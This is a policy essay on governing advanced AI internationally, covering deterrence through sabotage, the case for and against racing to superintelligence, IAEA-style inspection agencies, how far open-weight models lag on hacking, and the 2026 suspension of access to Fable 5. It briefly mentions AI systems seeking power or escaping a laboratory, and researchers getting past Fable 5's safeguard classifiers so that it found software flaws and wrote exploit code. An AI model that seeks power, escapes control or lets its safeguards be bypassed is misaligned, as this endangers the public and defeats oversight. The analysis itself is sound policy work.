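Even if a rival detects the bid and attacks, cyberattacks might not stop it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) raises the concern that a laboratory with very capable AI could use it to find and fix weaknesses in its own software, and might become almost immune to hacking. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field.) MAIM would then depend on missiles. A government might also bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a superintelligence there. Deterrence also requires every important decision-maker to believe in it, and the history of nuclear crises suggests that at least one will not.

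Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger of war comes from the attempt to build superintelligence, and that an agreed escalation ladder is safer than improvised attacks. They regard a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotaging it as self-defence. The two governments might disagree about which of them was making such a bid.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether deterrence or an open race brings the higher risk of nuclear escalation. They are more confident that deterrence will not stop AI progress for good. MIRI thinks that even successful sabotage would usually cause only a delay. If someone corrupts a training run, the developers can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In war games that a MIRI analyst observed, the American and Chinese teams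 often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects carried on more slowly. (MIRI admits that this is a small sample.)

The threat of delay may be too weak to deter a state. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 100 and a project has a 10 percent chance of surviving sabotage. The expected gain from continuing is then 10, and a cautious government will stop only if failure brings further punishment of more than about 11. If the chance of survival is 50 percent, the punishment has to exceed 100. The less reliable the sabotage, the more MAIM has to rely on threats against targets unrelated to AI, which MIRI considers much more likely to escalate out of control.

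Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a determined state continues its project. Defending the project against sabotage takes money and effort away from research. A state that ignores repeated warnings also reveals its intentions, which helps its rivals decide what to do next. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can build a more stable arrangement that they can verify.

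Deterrence might give researchers more time to work on controlling AI and governments more time to adapt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect this period to end when better algorithms, better hardware and methods of spreading a training run over many sites make huge data centres unnecessary, leaving no obvious target. They also warn that two states locked in mutual deterrence might build AI systems designed to prevail over an adversary, and that such systems may be more inclined to seek power for themselves. A truce of some years would fall far short of the several centuries that Convergence Analysis asks for, and its value would depend on how the two governments used the time.

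### Where nonproliferation and deterrence conflict

The two halves of the strategy are hard to reconcile within a laboratory, which must keep thieves out for information security but, under MAIM, leave a rival superpower able to monitor its work and, if necessary, sabotage it. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore advise states against hardening their projects so much that rivals see it as an escalation.

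Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of security for AI laboratories, on which the fifth level would stop even a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put most companies at level 2 or 3. The strategy requires laboratories secure enough to keep out a criminal gang but not the Chinese intelligence services. That range may be narrow, and it will narrow further if AI gives gangs skills that only states used to have. A laboratory that is too open may let its model reach the people the nonproliferation rules are meant to exclude, while one that is too secretive may lead the rival to assume the worst.

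MAIM also addresses only some of the dangers inside the exempt programmes. It gives each sponsor a reason not to race for dominance, and it discourages the fully automated research in which loss of control seems most likely. It does nothing about an AI system that escapes from a project well short of the red line, because the rival would have had no reason to threaten that project. It also does not protect a sponsor's citizens if their government uses AI against them without threatening anyone abroad.

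### The case for letting one leader win

Some people think the best solution is for one country to reach superintelligence first, safely, and use its lead to end the danger for everyone. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that year that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI. He wanted the coalition to share the benefits with countries that supported it, an offer he compared to Atoms for Peace.

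In this argument, the leader is far enough ahead to spend part of its lead on safety, so it can be more careful than states in a close race. It builds a superintelligence that does what it is told. It can then use that system to find and stop anyone else who tries to build a dangerous one, detect planned attacks with pathogens or malware, and offer other countries cures and economic growth in return for accepting the arrangement. The race ends because the leader has no competitors left. Before rejecting the conclusion, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out supporting arguments, including the claim that safety research advances mainly by working on and with the most capable models, so slowing down would delay safety too.

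This argument is serious because the world would face a one-time risk instead of one that recurs every year. If building the first superintelligence carried a one-time risk of 10 percent and made later years almost safe, the chance of a century without catastrophe would be about 90 percent, compared with 37 percent at a steady risk of 1 percent a year. A one-time risk of 10 percent is about the same as the total risk from a little over ten years at 1 percent a year. The argument depends on whether the one-time risk is really that low and whether the later years would be safe.

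### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is the most direct reply to the case for racing. Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions that the case needs: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They then argue that the same assumptions make a race self-defeating, because a state would have to get past three dangers in turn to win it.

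The first danger is war, because a rival that understood what was coming would see the project as a threat to its existence and might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories while it still could. The leader could escape this danger only if its rivals were unaware of the stakes, if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals thought they might win themselves. Unaware rivals would not be racing, so the leader would not need to beat them. A project of that size is unlikely to stay secret. Rivals who think they can win must be close behind, which leaves the leader no spare time for safety. Espionage makes the problem worse, since a rival that can steal the model can keep up, and one that cannot may feel that it has to attack.

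A state that got through this could still lose control of the superintelligence it built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is in general. They argue that it is more likely if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, because such an advantage probably requires capabilities to rise extremely fast, and control methods that worked on one system may then fail on its successor. Losing control would also be worse in that case, because the system would be able to defeat every army.

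The last danger is success. Whoever controlled a superintelligence that could defeat China could also defeat Congress and the courts. That might be one company, a project leader or a part of the security services, and Katzke and Futerman think a coup would become far more likely. If the leader had a 70 percent chance of getting past each danger, its chance of getting past all three would be about 34 percent. (The numbers are again invented, and a dictatorship is a different kind of failure from extinction, though a permanent one would fail Convergence Analysis's standard too.)

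Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree with much of this. They too reject an American Manhattan Project for AI, because they expect rivals to sabotage it. A defender of the leader could cite the critics of MAIM against both pairs of arguments. If rivals cannot see a bid, or can only delay it, the leader might get through unharmed. But nobody outside a hidden project can check its safety, so the leader would escape the risk of war by accepting a higher risk of losing control.

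The leader's case also needs the advantage to be decisive, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt. They suggest that a state might need to be at level 30 on some capability scale while its rivals were still at level 15, and that such leads are hard to get when competitors can copy a model's outputs, steal its weights or attack. Military power also depends on producing large numbers of weapons, which better AI would not achieve overnight. If they are right, losing the race would be less terrible, but winning it would not let the leader stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, so a lead small enough to pursue safely would probably not end the acute risk.

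### Whether restraint can hold without a winner

The remaining argument for racing is that the other side will race anyway. That is the logic of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing.

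If the rival holds back with probability *q*, restraint is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Restraint is better whenever *q* is above one ninth, about 11 percent. With these payoffs, even quite unreliable inspections could be enough to keep both sides from racing.

The result depends heavily on how much a state expects to gain by racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also oppose racing, but at one stage of their argument they rank racing alone as equal to mutual restraint. A state then loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back and gains if its rival races, so any doubt that the rival will hold back favours racing. They avoid this conclusion by arguing that the two states' choices are linked. Racing makes a rival more likely to race, while a state that holds back can use deterrence and agreements to influence its rival. Sabotage is useful even if it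 only delays a project, because it makes racing alone less valuable.

Katzke and Futerman show how a government could persuade itself to gamble on building superintelligence. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will go ahead. Someone would have to convince it that the Chinese risk was below 10 percent to change its mind.

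They believe that inspectors could provide that confidence, since a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres and would look different from ordinary commercial AI. But it may not look different if, as MIRI argues, AI abilities advance broadly, without a separate programme for the dangerous ones. Partly for this reason, MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. That line would be easier to monitor, but the sponsors could respect it only by limiting their own programmes long before either was close to superintelligence.

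## Proposals for an AI agency modelled on nuclear inspection

Most plans for an AI counterpart to the IAEA also begin with chips and data centres, though their designers usually want to regulate advanced AI rather than stop it. The idea became prominent in spring 2023, when three founders of OpenAI called for an IAEA for superintelligence and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported them. *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, gives the basic argument. Countries spread nuclear energy while slowing the spread of the bomb by controlling uranium and plutonium, and they could treat AI in a similar way. Anyone who copies the IAEA must decide whether to copy its exemption for the five nuclear-weapon states.

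### Belfield's four institutions

The most detailed plan comes from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He describes four institutions that governments could build over years or decades:

1. National regulators. A company planning to train a model with more than about 10²⁶ operations would notify its government and submit a risk assessment. Later it might need permission to start, as it would for a rocket launch. Independent testers would examine the model during and after training, and the regulator could block its release.
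2. An International AI Agency. It would set common standards for the national regulators, monitor companies and data centres, and help other countries benefit from AI.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would sell large quantities of the newest AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. Belfield models this on the NPT's rule for nuclear exports.
4. A partnership of the American government, its allies and leading Western companies. It would pool money to train the largest models at sites in the United States, under the protection of the American security services.

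Access to chips is the main incentive at every level. A company that evaded its regulator could not gather enough chips to train a leading model, and a country without an approved regulator could not import them. If the partnership did well, chip makers would sell their newest chips to it first, and perhaps eventually only to it. Even law-abiding companies would then have to join it or use older chips. Belfield thinks hoarding chips would not help anyone for long, because they go out of date within months or years. He also thinks the restrictions could be narrow, since they would apply to fewer than one in 400,000 chips made.

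Governments would start with a registry of who holds the chips, based on reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Later, inspectors could help verify a chip's location by sending it a puzzle that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must go both ways, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than about 1,000 kilometres away. Smugglers could not make a distant chip seem closer, because they can only delay its reply.

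In the leading states, the agency would first check paperwork, for example whether a company had published its safety policy and kept to it. It would then monitor data centres remotely, using methods that show whether chips are busy without revealing what they are computing. Visits would come last, when inspectors might open a few randomly chosen racks in the largest data centres to check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment. Belfield warns that this could take a long time, since the IAEA did not have its model inspection agreement until about thirteen years after its founding.

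On paper, this is much stricter on the sponsors than the NPT. Belfield lists no exempt countries, and the agency could oversee even the American-led partnership. But the penalty for refusing inspection would hardly threaten the United States, which leads the group that controls the chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory withhold what they make. Belfield considers whether allies could use that leverage to build their own project, but doubts that they would risk losing American military protection. He expects Washington to make the partnership's decisions and consult the other members. He rates the partnership above a purely corporate or national project on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility.

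China would probably be outside the agency. Belfield expects general rivalry, Chinese objections to export controls and American fears of espionage to keep it out, and he calls a joint US–Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. His sponsors are therefore a single bloc and not a condominium, which needs two rivals. He says the chips agreement would at least offer China a way out of the present export ban if others could verify its compliance. But an agency that will not admit China could hardly certify it, and until then the world's second-largest AI programme would go uninspected. To calm Chinese fears, Belfield suggests that the partnership could share edited risk assessments and eventually accept inspections like those between Washington and Moscow.

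Other countries would receive chips in return for compliance. Those that joined the partnership would also get its models, over the internet or through licensed local companies that held copies, much as power stations receive uranium that is not enriched enough for a bomb. Belfield thinks poorer countries outside the partnership might bargain for a share, but he leaves the terms to later research.

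### Certifying countries instead of laboratories

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organisation that would certify countries. It would examine whether a country had put the international standards into law and could reliably enforce them. National officials would deal with the laboratories, and international inspectors would enter companies only if the home government asked for them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, notes that international bodies for aviation, shipping and combating money laundering already monitor governments in this way, and that some observers also want intrusive inspections of large data centres.

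In one version of the standards, national regulators would license the training of any model above about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The numbers fit together reasonably well. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training. A thousand of them perform 4 × 10¹⁷, so a run of 10²⁴ operations takes

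10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A run at Belfield's higher threshold would take the same data centre about eight years. A developer could avoid licensing by spreading a large run over many small data centres, so Trager and colleagues suggest that licensing should also depend on how close together the chips are and how fast their connections are.

This plan explicitly covers only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as everything except AI "built under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They expected the serious risks to appear first in private companies, and thought that limits on military AI would take longer to agree. Methods tried on companies might later be useful for limiting military AI.

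Members would enforce the standards by refusing to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries and by no longer selling those countries chips. Trager and colleagues would consider making laws that require these restrictions a condition of certification. Governments usually fail to punish violators because each hopes that another will bear the cost. If the penalty were already law, they would have to act together to avoid imposing it.

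Third parties would do better under this proposal than under Belfield's. Besides chips and access to markets, they would get help with monitoring, a share of safe AI technology, and seats on the governing board. The advanced states might object to those seats. Trager and colleagues note that some countries are thought to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets, and they want safeguards to prevent this from happening again.

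### Access in return for restraint

Klein and Patrick, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), expect AI to be governed by a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no authority over one another, rather than by a single agency. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* also argues that consolidating AI governance would be premature, because decentralised efforts can adapt faster to a technology that nobody fully understands.

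Klein and Patrick's tasks for the complex include sharing AI's benefits, especially with low- and middle-income countries, and deterring dangerous uses by states and non-state actors. Linking these two tasks would produce a bargain similar to the NPT's, in which a country accepts limits on dangerous AI in exchange for help using the technology in medicine, education or farming. The offer might appeal to policymakers in the Global South, who, Klein and Patrick observe, tend to talk more about AI's opportunities than its risks.

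A loose collection of institutions would struggle to enforce this bargain. If one body distributed the benefits and another checked the limits, a country could accept the first and ignore the second. Klein and Patrick themselves warn that dissatisfied states can turn to a friendlier institution or set up their own. The sponsors could do the same. A state is subject only to inspections by bodies it has joined, so a leading state could exempt its laboratories by staying out of the inspecting body.

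### Can a national regulator replace foreign inspectors?

A programme exempt from international limits could still face domestic ones. The sponsor could regulate its own laboratories strictly, and the agency could check only that the national regulator did its job. National officials can hold security clearances, visit a laboratory every week and order it to stop immediately. Trager and colleagues similarly argue that national regulators should oversee companies, because they would protect trade secrets and respond faster to violations.

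This method would guard against loss of control in a sponsor's programme much better than the pure two-list arrangement, if the regulator had to approve a model before training began. A rule about release comes too late for a system that escapes while its developers are still testing it. The method would do less to prevent racing or abuse of power, because the regulator works for the government that wants to win.

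Military laboratories are a harder case. The exemption in Trager and colleagues' plan is narrower than it looks, since a company would need a licence to train a model even if it later sold the model to an army. But a government could avoid the licence by having the model built under its own authority, and stricter civilian rules would make that more attractive. Belfield makes no separate provision for military laboratories, although an American-led partnership guarded by the security services could easily take on military work.

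Foreign auditors would struggle to tell whether a government had labelled a project honestly. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Vaynman is also one of the two scholars behind the theory that the superpowers colluded over the NPT. She and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry recognisable features, such as watermarks or distinct hardware. The cartel would make the exempt programmes easier to identify without limiting them.

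A registry of chips might at least reveal how large the exempt programmes were. As a hypothetical example, if manufacturers had delivered 10 million chips to a country and its licensed data centres could account for 8 million, the other 2 million would be lost, smuggled abroad or in exempt programmes. Trager and colleagues think that tracking chips could help future efforts to regulate non-civilian AI. But a registry would not show what the army was training, and a government might refuse to report the total.

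Secret programmes can regulate themselves well, but an AI agency without access to military laboratories would have little more than the laboratories' rules to judge them by. The US Navy supervises its own nuclear reactors and has never reported a reactor accident, whereas several Soviet submarines had fatal ones. Outsiders could not have learned which navy was careful by reading its rules.

A regulator may also lack the power or the will to act. When Belfield wrote in 2024, an American executive order required companies to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in 2026 the federal centre that tests advanced models still could not stop a release. The United States would therefore have failed the test Belfield wants other countries to pass before they can buy chips. Even a regulator with full legal powers might hesitate to refuse a licence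 if its government shared Bessent's view that America cannot pause because China will not.

If the agency withdrew America's certificate, the other members would have to ban American AI products, which many of their own companies use. Trager and colleagues admit that if one key state left, others could follow, leaving a weaker agreement or none.

Aviation offers some hope that other countries will go against a leading state's regulator. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, China and then the European Union grounded the aircraft before the American regulator did. Keeping the planes out of their airspace removed the danger to people on the ground, but a ban on importing AI products would not give a country similar protection from an AI system that escaped from an American laboratory and spread over the internet. Trade penalties could still make the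 American government more careful beforehand, if it believed other countries would impose them.

### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

Belfield answers three criticisms of the IAEA analogy, including that governments agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. He replies that the main powers already see advanced AI as a possible threat to national security, and that tests of new models will provide better evidence than speculation. The alarm in Washington and Beijing over Claude Mythos in 2026 supports his reply where cyberattacks are concerned. But evidence that a model can help a hacker does not settle whether a laboratory might lose control of a later model, so governments could agree to restrain others long before agreeing to restrain themselves.

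Critics also say that inspectors cannot count software the way they count uranium. Belfield concedes this for a finished model but not for the process that produces it. He projects that a leading training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-class chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about what a city of a million people uses, which would be hard for inspectors to miss. This is a good reply, but it depends on the leading models continuing to need that much hardware. He says that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, ended that need. Monitoring training runs also does not help once somebody has copied a finished model.

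Belfield answers the charge that the IAEA has failed by pointing to its work on common standards, the spread of nuclear energy and the detection of violations, which most assessments judge a success. The NPT's record largely supports him on non-nuclear states, but it is not evidence that a similar agency could restrain the leading AI laboratories.

Trager and colleagues identify a more basic difference between nuclear and AI oversight. The permanent members of the UN Security Council all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and that shared interest made the IAEA easier to run. The leading AI states have less in common because each fears for its companies' secrets. The IAEA also had large nuclear industries to inspect in countries such as West Germany and Japan, whereas an AI agency that left out the United States and China would have little to inspect.

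### Leicht's case for preparing to react

Anton Leicht doubts that governments will create any such agency in advance. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, he argues that the political support does not exist, and that advocates wrongly treat the matter as a coordination problem, as if a clever enough design could satisfy everyone. In his view, the United States can regulate its own companies without foreign help and wants little from other countries on AI. A plan led by China would make Washington suspicious of anyone who joined it. Smaller powers have little leverage, and the leading countries may take their proposals as attempts to catch up.

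He also thinks that governments' views of AI change faster than diplomats can write treaties. The EU's AI Act began as technical market regulation, nearly failed when AI became a major political subject, and needed substantial revision. He argues that many governments had not grasped AI's importance, and cites their response to the American export rule of January 2025, which sorted the world into three groups for access to chips. He says India and much of the EU should have fought hard over their places but barely did.

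Leicht expects agreements to come after a shock, when leaders meet in a hurry and want something simple. A cyberattack or an engineered pathogen might prompt an agreement. An arms race that had become too expensive might also prompt one, as in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford its naval race and the United States had little need for more ships. He proposes that experts write short, separate measures now, so that leaders can adopt one without accepting a whole institution. His account fits the US–China talks of 2026 fairly well, since they followed a shock and produced little more than a dialogue and an incident channel.

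Waiting for a shock is dangerous if the first one could be a catastrophe, and Leicht admits that hurried treaties can go badly wrong, citing Versailles. The kind of agreement that follows also depends on who causes the shock. Of his two main examples, the 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran but not the six powers that negotiated with it, while the 1922 naval treaty limited the fleets of the states that negotiated it. A terrorist attack would probably lead to an agreement like the one with Iran. After an accident in a leading laboratory, the sponsors would need limits on their own programmes, as in 1922, and someone would need to have drafted those limits beforehand.

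## Open-weight models and access limits: how long capability can be kept from others

An agreement to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and third countries helps only while the sponsors have capabilities that the others lack. In 2026 they could not count on keeping that lead for long, because open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, matched the best closed models after roughly four to seven months. Anthropic, OpenAI and the American government tried to restrict who could use particular models, with mixed results.

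### How far behind the open models are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers identified the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no model was clearly ahead of it. On average, that date was four months earlier. The average gap in score was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

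The size of the lag depends on how "clearly" is defined. Because benchmark scores are noisy, the researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5 percent of those recalculations, which is generous to the open model. If they had required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag would have been six months. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so by the stricter test Kimi was at least five months behind at release.

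The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones. Closed laboratories also do not always release their best models, and outsiders cannot test the unreleased ones.

A government worried about attacks will care more about a model's hacking ability than its general score. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, puts the leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others suited to a security expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months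 earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind.

AISI also tested the models in simulated networks. One test is a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released a little under seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so the gap seemed to have narrowed.

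The simulated networks in these tests had no defenders trying to throw the attacker out, but AISI did not tune the open models for the tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The closed models that the open models matched date from February or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI does not claim that open models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

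Later results suggest that open models may take somewhat longer to catch up. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers jointly examined Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, and found it the best open model for offensive hacking but far behind the leading American ones. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. Vendors' tests can give more favourable results. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), two security companies found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models, but CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged it significantly less capable than the strongest of them.

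The effect of a lag also depends on how much AI improves in that time. In a study described by The Decoder, Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking tasks AI can complete, based on how long a human would need. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trail by about 5.7 months, so they can complete hacking tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. This is a real disadvantage for an attacker, but it hardly keeps the capability from them.

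### Where the leading open models come from

The best open models come from companies in China, one of the two countries that would sponsor an agency. Those near the top of Epoch AI's list are from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. OpenAI and Google publish weaker open models. France's Mistral and an institute in the United Arab Emirates have also published models, but none close to the top.

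An agency that restrained only non-state actors and third parties would have no authority over the American and Chinese open-weight releases that supply them. Washington and Beijing would each have to stop their own companies from publishing model weights, and neither has done so. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models reportedly does not cover open ones so far.

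American companies may also be unintentionally helping their Chinese competitors through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. Researchers at one of the security companies that tested GLM-5.2 suggested that Z.ai had illegally distilled it from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They have not proved this, and Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked. If they are right, a laboratory can keep its weights secret and a foreign competitor can still publish a model with much of the same ability a few months later.

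### Who lost access in 2026, and on what authority

Anthropic began the year's restrictions in April, when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected partners for defensive security work, though no law required this. On 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block apparent requests for help with an attack. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of the partners.

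Three days later, on 12 June, the American government intervened. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter ordering the company to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

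The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result, but if it is correct, the order took a useful tool from defenders while attackers could get the same help from a Chinese company.

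The Commerce Department sent the order as an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law supports the order. The department cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. It also relied on the concept of a "deemed export", under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can legally count as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only answers, never the weights, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to having a copy. A company challenged the order in court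 on 23 June.

The government relented before any ruling. On 26 June it let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days, but many of Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to promise to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Secretary kept the option of reimposing the controls.

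OpenAI limited access to two models that year. In June it confined GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the public launch. In September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and kept the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers under its own safety rules.

The June order showed that a government can cut off a closed model within hours. It also restricted access on grounds that had little to do with danger. Under its terms, an American criminal could have gone on using Fable 5 while the security team of a British hospital could not, though in practice both lost access. The decision did not need agreement from the State, Defense or Energy departments, as export-control chief Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that companies now know his agency has "tools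 at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary framework. Those tools work on an American company that runs its own model, but they would not retrieve a model that Z.ai has already published.

### How long before others can train their own

Suppose that nobody published or stole a dangerous model. Others would eventually be able to build one anyway, because better methods keep reducing the computing that a given capability needs. If the capability takes *C* operations to train today, the regime can detect and stop training runs above *T* operations, and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then it reaches the threshold after *t* years, when *C*/*r*ᵗ = *T*. Solving for *t* gives

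*t* = ln(*C*/*T*) ÷ ln *r*.

Let *C* be 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a closed model that the American company xAI released in July 2025. Let *T* be 10²⁴, one of the licensing thresholds that Trager and colleagues suggested. The requirement then has to fall 500-fold. The table gives the wait in years for that threshold and for two looser ones.

| Smallest training run the regime can stop | Requirement falls 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 16 times a year |
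|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 10²⁴ operations | 5.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Nobody knows the right rate. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a factor of 2.8 a year. Their margin of error was five to fourteen months, or a factor of about 5.3 to 1.8 a year. Rates of 6 and 16 are assumptions about how much progress may have sped up since.

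Comparisons of individual models do not settle how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, beat the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index with less than a sixth of its training compute. The models came out 21 months apart, which implies a fall of at least 2.8 times a year. Google's small Gemma 2 model came within about 2 points of a mid-2023 version of GPT-4 with a fiftieth of the compute, which implies a fall of more than 20 times a year. However, Google trained Gemma 2 partly to imitate a larger model, and the figure excludes that model's compute.

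The starting figure is at least as uncertain as the rate. In January 2026 Moonshot published Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher than Grok 4 and took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is nearly 90 times fewer than the figure for Grok 4, less than seven months later, and the drop is far too fast to be a general trend. More likely xAI used its chips inefficiently, Epoch AI's estimate is too high, or Moonshot's model does better on benchmarks than in real work. If Kimi K2.5 does equal Grok 4, the compute needed to match Grok 4 would reach the 10²⁴ threshold in about 1.6 years if it falls 3-fold a year, and in less than eight months if it falls 16-fold a year.

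A regime could try to keep up by lowering its threshold every year. If the threshold fell by a factor of three each year, it would be about 4 × 10²¹ operations after five years. One server with eight H100 chips could do that many in about two weeks, at the speed assumed earlier. Inspectors who now look for very large data centres would have to look for single machines, including those in universities and hospitals.

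### Could keeping models closed make the world less safe?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open models can push people towards places without oversight. Most countries cannot train an advanced model. Only 39 have public cloud regions, and nine of those offer no AI chips. For many governments in the Global South, downloading a model that someone else trained is the most practical way to have AI they control. If the leading states take that away and offer nothing in return, Gomes expects users to turn to informal channels, smuggled chips and providers outside Western rules, leaving regulators able to see less than they do now.

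There is some evidence that people get around access limits. The US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 a chip, that would be roughly 5,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in less than a week, though a run of 5 × 10²⁶ would take them more than seven years. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that their staff were using forbidden public AI tools.

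The survey covers office workers who want help with a memo, though, and most of them would probably accept a supervised alternative, whereas a terrorist would not. The smuggling shows that some buyers evade controls, but not that the controls increased the number of advanced chips in dangerous hands. The argument is strongest against a complete ban, and Gomes does not ask for unrestricted openness. He concedes that a restriction with a good substitute, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services, would keep more users where they can be monitored. He would rather let weights spread and build the controls into the chips, which could record what they run and limit unapproved programs.

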